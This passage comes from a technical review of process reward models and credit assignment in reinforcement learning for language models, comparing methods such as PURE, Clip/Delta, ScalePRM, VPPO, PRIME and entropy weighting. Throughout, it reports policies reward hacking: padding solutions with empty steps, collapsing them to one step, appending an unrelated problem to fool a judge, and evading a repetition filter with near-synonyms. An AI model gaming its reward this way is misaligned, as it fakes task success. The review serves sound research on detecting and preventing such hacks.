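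The minimum contributes to this hack as well. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a very short solution is safest under an imperfect PRM. In the nine-step example, stopping after the plan would raise the minimum from −0.70 to 0.75, a far larger gain than the same change would bring to the sum. The policy can learn this only after it samples such replies, which may be why the hack took hundreds of training steps to appear. Rewarding checked answers discourages the hack directly, because an empty reply is never correct.

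### The collapse at step 365

Checking final answers did not prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM rewards in a mixed run on Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, the wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than the correct ones, without visible harm. At step 361, some solutions that the checker accepted were also highly repetitive or reached the length limit. Rewards and accuracy then collapsed within five updates.

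Cheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding these repetitive "correct" solutions caused the collapse. The answer checker compares only final answers, and the PRM's training data contained no such repetition. The team tried using a program that detects repeated strings to give these solutions a reward of 0, but this hardly helped because the model began to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program could not detect. Since the fix failed, it remains possible that the doubled PRM rewards encouraged repetition by themselves.

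### What the minimum does to corrections

PURE changes the goal from getting a correct answer to making the lowest step score as high as possible. This is not a form of potential-based shaping, so the best policy is not guaranteed to stay the same. The change of goal matters most for solutions in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it.

An earlier example reads "15% of 80 is 14. No, it is 12. 12 + 7 = 19." Suppose the PRM scores its three steps at −0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and scores another solution that makes the same mistake and continues from it at −0.8 and −0.7. Both solutions have a minimum of −0.8. The correction in the first and the continued error in the second both have a return of zero, so the PRM reward does not favor the correction. Summing the scores does favor it, with totals of +1.0 and −1.5. A later step should make up for an earlier mistake only if it repairs the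 mistake, not merely because it scores well.

How much this harms a model depends on how the PRM scores corrections. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that after a first error, it can be unclear what counts as a correct step. An experiment that counts successful corrections under both rules would show how much harm is done. In the mixed runs, the outcome reward favours corrected solutions, but only on a tenth of the problems.

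PURE's returns have another flaw, because the program divides the minimum among the steps only after the solution is complete. Suppose the first step scores 0.5, and the policy can end with a step that scores 0.9 or one that scores 0.4. The better step gets a return of 0, because the first step is still the worst, while the poorer step becomes the worst and gets 0.4. Training then favours the poorer step. The approximation has the same flaw, with returns of about 0.02 and 0.29 at T = 0.1. Crediting every step with the minimum of the whole solution would give the better step 0.5 and the poorer one 0.4, so training would favour the better step. PURE does still penalise serious errors, since a step with a negative score gets a return below zero.

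### Replications with other reward models

Gadetsky and colleagues reused PURE's code and credit rule with two new PRMs, both built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. They trained one on PRM800K's human labels and the other without labels, using the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step.

With the PRM trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, even though the reward used the lowest step score. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lasted several hundred steps. With the unsupervised PRM, both models completed training without signs of hacking, even without checked answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three tests, compared with 43.2% after training on checked answers alone. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, eventually hacked both PRMs. Taking the lowest score can therefore fail as quickly as adding up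 the scores did in the original study, and the choice of PRM matters at least as much as the choice between the two methods. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain why the unsupervised PRM was more robust.

PURE's PRM failed early when it was used to train another model. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on rewards from this PRM, without checked answers. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by step 20, then fell to 0% at around step 40. Training with two other PRMs led to the same collapse. The experiment tested the PRM but may not have tested taking the lowest step score.

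### Successors to the minimum

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) returns to adding up step rewards, but none of its rewards can be positive. Its reward model, CRM, estimates h, the probability that a step makes a correct answer unreachable, given that the solution was on track before that step. The step's reward is log(1 − h), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct.

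Under this rule, good steps cannot make up for a bad one. If the chances of staying on track are 0.99, 0.99, 0.05 and 0.99, the total is about −3.03. Three mediocre steps at 0.8 each total about −0.67 and rank higher. A mistake that the solution can still recover from should also have little effect on the total, because h concerns only errors that put the correct answer out of reach. Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, but their potential does not return to zero at the end. The reward is therefore a separate objective, and it is only as good as the estimates of h.

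They compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Averaged over six tests, the scores were:

| Reward | Without checked answers (%) | With checked answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | – | 43.7 |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |

PURE's results fall in the same order as those of the original study, where the PRM alone roughly matched checked answers and mixing the two did better. With the ordinary PRM, the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions as accuracy fell. Phrases such as "let's check" became more frequent under CRM but barely increased under the ordinary PRM. Zhang and colleagues did not report this measure for PURE, so the comparison doesn't show whether taking the minimum discourages checking.

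Liu and colleagues address PURE's penalty on correct steps that come before a mistake. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average these correct openings made up 34% of the steps. For 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from a correct opening of a failed attempt.

Liu and colleagues' method, VPPO, uses the PRM only to find the first error in a solution with a wrong final answer. It then gives extra reward to the steps before that error. VPPO does not apply the PRM to solutions with a correct final answer, so one that corrects an earlier mistake still gets the full reward. VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average over eight tests, but Liu and colleagues did not compare it with PURE.

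*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the idea of the worst step to training the PRM. The PRM learns step scores from final outcomes alone, using a weighted sum that gives the weakest steps the most weight. The paper still describes reinforcement learning with PRMs as susceptible to reward hacking. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) instead rewards the change in a partial solution's estimated usefulness. Without outcome rewards, training on this signal stayed stable, while training on ordinary PRM scores improved at first and then collapsed.

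Another option is to stop using step scores before the policy learns to exploit them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos with both step and outcome rewards. When the weight on the step rewards was fixed, the step rewards kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. Lowering that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. On one type of editing task, the model improved by 0.141 over its score before training, compared with 0.050 when trained on outcomes alone. This schedule needs an outcome reward for the rest of training, so it cannot make up for a lack of checked answers.

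## Models that add or drop steps to raise their reward

A step reward needs a rule for dividing a solution into steps, which usually splits the text at blank lines, headings or tags. The policy writes these markers, so it can change its reward by changing the layout of a solution. PURE's model, for example, left out blank lines to turn a whole solution into one step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that in mathematical reasoning, some models add many correct but unnecessary steps, and others write extremely few.

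### Needless steps and two early fixes

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. The reward was the sum of a process reward model's (PRM's) step scores, each between 0 and 1, plus 5 for a correct final answer. In the PRM's training data, they labelled a step correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. Because the label depends only on whether the right answer can still be reached, a harmless step that adds nothing can be labelled correct.

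During training, solutions grew longer and the number of steps rose sharply. In one example, a model asked for the tenth term of a sequence wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9, and then steps that contained only a word or an emoji. The PRM scored these last steps at just 0.12 to 0.20, but even low scores added to the total. At 0.15 each, 34 empty steps add more reward than a correct answer. The solution's total reward was 146.42, which requires more than 140 steps.

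Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with zero:

min(score − η, 0)

Good steps then get no reward and poor steps get a negative one, so extra steps can never raise the total. Delta instead rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step gets its full score, and the final step gets only the reward for the answer. For a five-step solution whose first four scores are 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.12, the rewards are 0.01, 0.77, 0.08, 0.12 and 0. They add up to 0.98, the first step's score, and this total stays the same however many steps follow.

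On the MATH test set, with the model always picking its most probable token, the accuracies were:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.9 |
| Correct answers only | 30.6 |
| With summed PRM scores, after one epoch | 11.2 |
| With normalized PRM scores, after five epochs | 12.4 |
| With Clip | 30.3 |
| With Delta | 30.7 |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.4 |

Delta alone leaves a small incentive to pad. Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta a step's return equals its own score plus the reward for the answer, whatever the later steps score. In the example, the third step has a return of 0.20 from the PRM, while a final step in its place would have had 0. If the extra step doesn't affect the answer, training still reinforces it more than finishing. Applying Clip first removes this incentive. With a threshold of 0.9, the same step would have a return of −0.70 from the PRM,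 so finishing would have the higher return.

The fixes prevented the damage, but the PRM added little. Across six models, Clip and Delta together beat training on correct answers alone by an average of 0.4 points on MATH. The lead was 1.2 points when the models sampled tokens at random.

Another option is to penalize repetition directly. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), policies often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. Its reward subtracts 0.3 if the PRM flags circular reasoning in a solution that misses the exact answer. This works only if the PRM detects the repetition, and PURE's model got past a similar filter by using near-synonyms.

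DeepSeek decided against process reward models (PRMs) for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and its January 2025 report gave three reasons. General reasoning has no clear definition of a step. Judging an intermediate step is difficult, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources. The lack of a definition also makes reward hacking easier, because a policy can redefine a step in whatever way earns the most reward.

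### ScalePRM's four ways of using a step-level judge

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared several reward formulas using the same judge. The judge is a 14-billion-parameter language model that explains its view of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. Its training labels came from majority votes among 16 automatic checks, which did not use known answers. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was first trained to put each step between tags, then trained with GRPO on the judge's rewards.

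In the first attempts at rewarding only the final verdict, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The policy had learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve. Asked how many minutes a walk takes, it answered 2.5 instead of 204 and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the judge gave the whole reply 1.0. With a judge trained to give only a verdict, training collapsed in the same way, but not until about step 400.

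Rahman and colleagues stopped this with format rules. A solution must contain exactly one answer tag and one boxed expression, with nothing after the answer, or its reward is zero. They also tried three ways of including the marks for individual steps:

| Reward or credit | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| 40% share of steps marked correct, 60% final verdict | To split simple operations into many steps |
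| Verdict-based credit, only for steps whose mark agrees with the verdict | To write more and more steps |
| 80% verdict-based credit, 20% credit from step marks divided by the number of steps | To put the whole solution into one step |

With the 40/60 reward, the policy correctly solved a problem about number bases in 19 reasoning steps at training step 80 and in 39 at training step 270. The longer solution used separate steps for remarks, such as noting that a numeral "is another number in base b". This reward also produced the lowest accuracy of the four designs.

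The final system's reward uses the verdict and the format rules but not the step marks. It averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% after training on checked answers. Checking each step still improved the verdict. On three of the tests, accuracy was 41.1% with the judge that explained its step marks and 33.5% with the verdict-only judge. Accuracy rose to 44.0% when only steps whose marks agreed with the verdict received credit. Rahman and colleagues mention step penalties as the remedy for changes in step count but give no formula, so this result is hard to interpret or repeat.

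### Vanishing step markers in ExpRL

In *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a model almost stopped marking its steps during training. The method prepares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for later training on checked answers. It splits each solution at "###", a heading marker the model already used. A judge then compares each partial solution with a human-written solution that the policy never sees, and scores its progress from 0 to 1. Before this training, 98.3% of solutions contained at least one marker, but afterwards a large fraction contained one or none.

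Xiang and colleagues blame the length limit, which gave any solution longer than 16,384 tokens a reward of zero. Solutions grew steadily during training, then shortened sharply once they began to reach the limit. In a run without the limit, the number of markers stayed much more varied, but that run also used a different Qwen3 model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the limit.

Accuracy did not visibly fall. After the later training on checked answers, the model averaged 51.3% over four tests, compared with 48.2% for a model trained with GRPO in both stages. But a version of ExpRL that scored only complete solutions averaged 51.9%, so dividing the solutions into steps did not raise the average.

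### What one extra step earns

We can explain most of these changes in step count by using the formulas to calculate how the reward changes when the policy adds a step that does not affect the answer.

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, an extra step adds its own score to the total. Gao and colleagues' process reward model (PRM) never gave a negative score, so every extra step increased the total reward.

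When the reward averages step scores, an extra step raises it if that step scores above the current average. Suppose a solution has 19 steps and the ScalePRM judge marks two of them incorrect. The share of correct steps contributes 0.4 × 17/19 = 0.358 to the reward. Adding 20 trivial steps, all marked correct, raises this to 0.4 × 37/39 = 0.379 without fixing either mistake. If every step is already marked correct, padding doesn't raise the reward.

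A gain of 0.02 from padding can affect training even when the verdict is worth 0.6, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If all 16 solutions get the same verdict, and the padded half earn 0.379 for their steps while the others earn 0.358, the padded solutions get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. The step average then has as much influence as the verdict has in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

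Matching the credit to the step marks creates a different incentive. A step marked correct keeps its positive credit if the solution's verdict is positive, and gets zero instead of negative credit if the verdict is negative. If half the solutions succeed, a trivial step marked correct gets +0.5 on average, whereas it would get zero under ordinary GRPO. Rahman and colleagues attribute the growth to the judge missing errors in long solutions, which they say lets most steps keep their credit. By their formula, this is true only of accepted solutions, because in rejected ones missed errors remove almost all of the penalty.

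The design that led to one-step solutions gives each correct step 1/K, where K is the number of steps. Ten correct steps therefore earn 10 × 1/10 = 1, the same total as a single correct step. Rahman and colleagues point out that the reward for each step is diluted when there are several, but this doesn't change the total. The total depends on length because the group's average reward is subtracted from every step. If that average is 0.1, a solution whose steps are all correct has a total of 1 − 0.1K before scaling, which is 0.9 for one step and 0 for ten. Cheng and colleagues found the same fault in the baseline that led PURE's model to write one-step solutions.

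In ExpRL, adding a step doesn't change a solution's total credit, because the credits for its segments always add up to zero, however many markers it contains. The first segment gets the judge's score after it minus the final score, and each later segment gets the change in the judge's score. For example, if the scores after three segments are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the credits are −0.75, +0.25 and +0.5.

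Markers still affect the update when the total is constant, because each token is updated according to its own credit. The opening of this solution gets −0.75, although the solution improved throughout. Without markers, the whole solution would be one segment and every token would get zero. Training may therefore discourage openings that lead to marked, improving solutions. Once the markers are gone, the step signal can't restore them, since a one-segment solution gets zero credit whether it is good or bad. This can't fully explain the loss of markers, because they remained in the run without a length limit, but it could have added to the limit's effect.

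### Crediting only the steps before the first error

If the number of steps distorts a total or average of the PRM's scores, it might be safer to use the PRM only to find the first error in a failed solution, as VPPO does. Liu and colleagues count the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error, a threshold they chose on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating first errors. The policy therefore gains nothing by raising a step's score from 0.85 to 0.99.

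Before subtracting the group average, VPPO assigns 1 to every token of a correct solution. In a failed solution, tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0, so the method can learn even when every solution in a group fails. For a simplified tree of H reasoning steps with few correct paths, Liu and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, learning from outcomes takes at least on the order of 2ᴴ/H samples, while learning from the prefix reward takes only on the order of H.

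The policy still learned to add steps. The program identified steps by markers such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", which the prompt asked the policy to write. Suppose a 200-token step contains a mistake in its last 50 tokens. As a single step, all 200 tokens get 0. If the policy divides it into four 50-token steps, the first three pass, and their 150 tokens get 0.5, including two of the new markers. Training then makes such markers more likely.

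Liu and colleagues responded by withholding the reward from the end of the correct opening, for as many tokens as the prompt contains. With a prompt of 100 tokens, only the first 50 tokens of the divided step keep their reward, and none of the new markers does. The total number of rewarded tokens still rises by 150, because the cut now falls later in the solution. But the other 100 of these tokens come before the divided step, so rewarding them does not directly reinforce the division. In training, withholding this reward substantially reduced the number of steps.

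The cut length is a rule of thumb that worked best in these experiments, and Liu and colleagues do not expect it to suit every case. They acknowledge that the method still depends on how the steps are formatted. Padding well before the first error falls outside the cut, so it keeps its reward.

Rewarding a correct opening can also teach a model not to finish the task. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes early trials of first-error credit in agents, which act through a series of turns. On WebShop, a simulated online store, first-error credit lowered the task score by 42 points relative to GiGPO, the method it was added to. Agents earned credit for browsing correctly even if they never bought anything. On Search-R1, where agents answer questions using a search engine, success fell to 0% and 96% of attempts ended without an answer. Agents earned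 credit for searching but not for answering, and an answer could be wrong. These trials used earlier protocols than the paper's main experiments, so the losses are only a rough guide. The replacement reward measures progress by which of the task's requirements the agent has met, and on Search-R1 it includes a term for committing to an answer.

### Steps that a proof checker defines

Formal proofs remove the doubt about where a step begins and whether it is valid. Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which a proof consists of commands called tactics. Lean's grammar determines where each tactic starts, so a model cannot create extra tactics by adding headings. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used the checker's messages about individual tactics as a training signal for two 7-billion-parameter models.

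Every tactic in a complete proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's success rate from each tactic's score and add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage only at the tactic's first token, which usually names the command and so determines the kind of step.

Suppose one of four proofs succeeds. The tactic term is 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 in the successful proof. In a failed proof, it is −0.30 before the error and −0.35 from the error onwards. A valid tactic in a failed proof is therefore penalized almost as much as an invalid one, and most of the tactic term reflects only whether the whole proof succeeded. The difference between valid and invalid tactics matters more when all four proofs fail, because GRPO then gives no signal, while the tactic term is −0.05 before the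 error and −0.1 from the error onwards.

Padding a failed proof never earns positive credit under this rule. In a successful proof, a redundant tactic does get positive credit, but the baseline offsets this on average. If the tactic leaves the chance of success at the group's rate p, its average credit is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−0.05 − p) = −0.05(1 − p)

This is slightly negative, but the credit can become positive when a proof is going better than the group average, so some incentive to add tactics remains. In practice, the average proof length stayed stable. The 1,024-token limit and the 15-second limit on checking also discouraged long proofs, although a proof that ran out of time scored 0 for its tactics, slightly better than one that failed within the time limit.

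Kim and Yun measured how often at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. For the model STP-Lean, the results were:

| Training | MiniF2F (%) | ProofNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Whole-proof reward only (GRPO) | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |

MiniF2F's test set has 244 competition-style problems, so the lead over GRPO amounts to about three problems. On ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics, the combined method led GRPO by 18.6% to 17.4% with 32 attempts but showed no gain with 64. Which tokens received the tactic credit mattered about as much as whether it was used at all. On MiniF2F, giving it to all tokens lowered the score from 59.2% to 57.8%, and giving it to the last token lowered the score to 57.5%.

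Lean guarantees that an accepted tactic is logically sound, but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. A model can add valid tactics that make no progress, which is a reason to keep the score for valid tactics in failed proofs below zero. Kim and Yun found the fixed scores somewhat sensitive to the model and dataset. They tested only models that write Lean code directly, and left open how to reward steps when a model first reasons at length in ordinary language.

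## Credit weights taken from the model's own probabilities

Step judges and proof checkers use information from outside the policy. Several other methods use only final outcomes, sometimes with a reference solution, and the probabilities that language models assign to a text. Computing these probabilities for a finished solution does not require sampling continuations or collecting step labels. The rule on token weights helps to find these methods' biases, because a weight that depends on the sampled token or on later text can favour some tokens over others that are equally good.

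### Predicting the outcome from a partial solution

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early method of this kind for games with delayed rewards. At every step, a recurrent network predicts the final score from the game so far. The reward for each action is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the end makes the rewards add up to the actual score. For text, these changes are TD errors, such as the +0.3, −0.6 and +0.8 in the three-step solution with the lucky ending.

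Because each game's total score is unchanged, the best policy stays the same however poor the predictions are. If the predictions are exact, the rewards that follow an action average to zero. An algorithm can then judge the action by its own reward alone, which removes the noise from everything that happens later. With inexact predictions, this shortcut biases the update just as GAE does at λ = 0, and return equivalence does not prevent this bias. RUDDER therefore has variants that also estimate the later rewards.

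RUDDER learned faster than plain PPO on 32 of 52 Atari games and reached higher final scores on 29. The gains were clearest in games with long delays before rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that prediction errors can create rewards where nothing has changed, and that their network has trouble with very long sequences. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews later methods, which fit step rewards directly to the observed total or divide it evenly.

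In mathematical text, a predictor might learn that correct answers tend to come with confident wording, and then reward the wording. The Atari experiments provide no evidence on this.

### RREDCoT: how likely the known answer has become

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, adapt RUDDER to reasoning models and use the policy itself as the predictor. Their program splits a solution at markers such as line breaks, then merges neighbouring pieces until the desired number of segments remains. After each segment, it computes the probabilities that the policy assigns to the known answer y* and to a reference solution u*. The segment's raw weight is the change in both:

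σₜ = [p(y* | sₜ₊₁) − p(y* | sₜ)] + [p(u* | sₜ₊₁) − p(u* | sₜ)]

The program rescales these weights over the solution and multiplies each by the advantage of the whole solution.

The method uses one reference solution to represent all the ways of solving the problem, so it underestimates the value of a partial solution. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive this bias and expect it to be small when correct solutions resemble each other. But if the reference uses algebra and the policy produces a geometric proof, a good step can make the reference solution less likely. In their tests, the weights resembled Monte Carlo estimates most closely towards the end of a solution.

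The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained for 500 steps, with solutions of up to 25,000 tokens. RREDCoT averaged 74.5% over five tests, compared with 72.2% for GRPO. It was 5.8 points ahead on AIME 2024 and 1.7 points behind on AIME 2025. RREDCoT also needed 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, so these results do not show that it outperforms GRPO when both use the same amount.

RREDCoT's weights depend on the text the policy chose and, because they are rescaled, on everything that follows. Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that weights adding up to 1 satisfy return equivalence and leave the best policy unchanged. But return equivalence applies to rewards, where a token's credit includes the rewards that come after it, and RREDCoT gives each segment only its own share. The weights in the main experiment also don't add up to 1 when some are negative, because the rescaling divides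 by the sum of the absolute values. For example, the absolute values of +0.5, −0.2 and +0.3 add up to 1, so rescaling leaves these changes as they are, with a sum of 0.6.

Negative weights cause a worse problem in wrong solutions. A segment that makes the right answer less likely has a negative weight, and the solution has a negative advantage, so their product is positive. As the formula stands, training would reinforce the mistake.

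A smaller experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model avoids this by keeping all weights positive. It measures changes in the probability of the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The resulting model averaged 56.5% across five tests, compared with 55.6% for an existing model trained with GRPO on the same data. Both figures come from the best of two or three checkpoints.

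Either version could favour early guesses. A sentence such as "the answer is probably 19" makes the model much more likely to answer 19, so if 19 is correct, the sentence would receive a large share of the credit, even if the calculation came later. This follows from the formula, but the experiments did not test for it.

### PRIME's implicit step reward

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, compute a reward for every token from the probabilities of two language models. In their method, PRIME, both models start as copies of the policy. The reference model, π_ref, stays fixed, while the reward model, π_φ, learns from the outcomes of the policy's solutions. The reward for token aₜ is

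r(aₜ) = β log [π_φ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]

with β = 0.05. A token that the reward model considers twice as likely as the reference model does earns 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035.

The probability of a whole solution y is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The token rewards therefore add up to a score for the solution:

Σₜ r(aₜ) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

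Training converts this score to a probability with the logistic function and fits it to the outcome. A score of 0 means a predicted 50% chance that the answer is correct, and a score of 2.2 means 90%. The reward model is trained without step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), an earlier study of such reward models, found that adding step-level training data brought no further improvement. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses the same sum over an agent's turns to compare two attempts at a task.

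Cui and colleagues tested PRIME on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model that they had first fine-tuned on worked solutions. After 240 steps, the model averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming tests with PRIME and 36.9% with training on outcomes alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME needed about half the time. Its test average had been 36.5% at step 160, slightly lower than at step 80, so a single checkpoint is a rough guide. In a longer comparison of 800 steps, PRIME led by 3.7 points.

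The reward model has to keep learning as the policy changes. Cui and colleagues tried one pretrained on 500,000 additional examples. When they kept it fixed, it distinguished right solutions from wrong ones well at first, but its accuracy fell as the policy's solutions moved away from its training data. Reward models that kept learning from new solutions became more accurate. A reward model that began as a copy of the starting policy also worked better than the pretrained one.

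### What PRIME's token rewards add

PRIME credits each token with its own reward, all later token rewards and the outcome reward. With no discounting (γ = 1) and before any baseline is subtracted, the token rewards in this sum add up to the score of the whole solution minus the score of the text before the token. The earlier text's score acts as a baseline, so the average policy update is the same as if the whole score were given at the last token, and splitting the score over the tokens changes only the noise in the update.

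PRIME thus works less like a search for decisive steps than like a second, learned outcome reward. The expected score under the policy π can be written as

β [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_φ)]

where both KL divergences cover whole solutions. The score pushes the policy away from the reference model and towards the reward model. If the reward model has learned what makes solutions correct, this helps. If it has learned only a style that correct solutions happen to share, such as confident phrasing, the policy will adopt the style. Regular updates limit this, because wrong solutions in the same style soon lower its score.

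This reading fits one of PRIME's comparisons, in which using the implicit scores only as a baseline for the outcome reward did clearly worse than adding them as rewards. A run that gave the same score once, at the last token, would show how much the token rewards contribute.

PRIME's baseline, an average reward per token, introduces the same dependence on length that led PURE's model to write one-step solutions. For example, if the average is −0.0005, subtracting it adds 0.5 to a solution's total for every 1,000 extra tokens, which is half the reward for a correct answer. The average is likely to be negative early in training, because the expected score of solutions sampled from the reference model is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_φ), which is never positive. PRIME should favour longer solutions while the average is negative, and shorter ones if it later becomes positive. These are predictions from the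 formula, not observations from the training runs.

### The policy compared with its own starting model

A simpler version drops the separate reward model and uses log π_θ − log π_ref, where π_θ is the policy. Singh and colleagues included this reward as a control in their matched-compute study. In their alignment test, its cosine with the reference gradient was −0.01 ± 0.08, no better than the −0.01 ± 0.06 for Monte Carlo credits shuffled within each completion. Without shuffling, those credits reached 0.84.

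The policy's log-ratio changed how credit varied within a completion, but in a direction unrelated to accuracy. The log-ratio measures how far training has already moved the policy on each token. If an earlier update accidentally made "therefore" more likely, "therefore" now receives a positive reward, which could make it more likely still.

This result shows that a log-ratio is not informative just because it has the same form as PRIME's. Zhang similarly classes policy ratios as proxies for credit unless researchers check them against sampled continuations or interventions. The result does not refute PRIME, because PRIME's reward model is a separate network that learns from the latest outcomes, while the control receives outcome information only indirectly, through earlier policy updates. The test also covered only one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and good alignment did not guarantee better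 training in the same study.

### Training only where the policy is uncertain

Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token:

Hₜ = −Σₐ π(a | sₜ) log π(a | sₜ)

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half the tokens had entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had entropy above 0.672. Entropy was high for words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", and low for word endings and parts of formulas.

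Wang and colleagues then trained three models with DAPO, using only the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy. The other 80% got a weight of zero. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens (%) | Accuracy, top 20% (%) | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
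| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The 32-billion-parameter model gained the most, improving by 11 points on AIME 2025. The 8-billion-parameter model did much worse when trained on only the other 80% of tokens than when trained on all of them.

Entropy describes the distribution from which the policy draws a token, so the weight is the same whichever token it draws. The cut-off depends on the whole batch, but a single token hardly affects it. Entropy selection therefore does not directly favour "wait" over another word at the same point, even though "wait" often appears among the selected tokens. It does affect which choices the policy improves, and because the policy uses the same parameters for all texts, this can change its behaviour elsewhere.

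A weight of zero also removes the direct correction of confident mistakes. If the policy gives a wrong step 99% probability and a right one 1%, the entropy is only 0.056, far below the cut-off. Skipping the update usually matters little, because when the policy samples the 99% token, the gradient on that token's logit is only 0.01 times the advantage. But in the rare case that it samples the right step, the gradient would normally be 0.99 times the advantage, and entropy selection discards that update too.

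Solutions became 24% to 61% longer on average, and the policy's overall entropy stayed higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that concentrating on uncertain tokens helps the model explore. It is unclear from these averages whether the extra length contains useful checks or mere hesitation. S-trace also favoured uncertain tokens but shortened solutions, though under a much lower length limit, so selecting uncertain tokens does not by itself determine whether solutions get longer or shorter.

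He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* that entropy is an upper limit on how much information a token can carry, on average, about the outcome. A nearly certain token can therefore carry little. But high entropy does not mean that a choice matters, since two synonyms can be equally likely and lead to the same answer.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training on one group of tokens at a time. Among tokens from correct solutions, training on the low-entropy ones took 5.5 times as many steps as training on the high-entropy ones to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024, and the policy's entropy collapsed. Among tokens from wrong solutions, training on the high-entropy ones was about 1.5 times as fast as training on the low-entropy ones.

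HAPO scales up the credit of tokens with above-average entropy and scales down the credit of the rest, without changing its sign. With the paper's settings, no token's credit changes by more than 10%. Confident mistakes therefore still get almost their full penalty, whereas a weight of zero would remove it.

### Counterfactual sensitivity

Another way to weight a token is by how its probability changes when an added prompt calls the policy's solution right or wrong. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) recomputed the probability of every token in 400 finished solutions under two such prompts. One praised the solution and called its answer correct, and the other condemned it and called its answer wrong.

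If these changes measured a token's contribution to the answer, the two prompts should push its probability in opposite directions, but they rarely did. Between 82% and 85% of tokens hardly changed under either prompt. Among the tokens that changed noticeably under both, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. Large changes mostly affected words such as "But", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and mathematical operators barely changed.

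He, Wu and Wang therefore treat a large change as a reason to give a token less credit. Their method, CSCR, defines the sensitivity s of a token as the larger of the two changes in log-probability, ignoring the sign. Tokens with s below 0.05 have a weight of 1, and the others have

w = 1 − 0.2 (1 − e^(−10(s − 0.05)))

A token with s = 0.15 has a weight of about 0.87, and no weight falls below 0.8. The program then divides all weights by their average over the solution, so the total credit stays the same.

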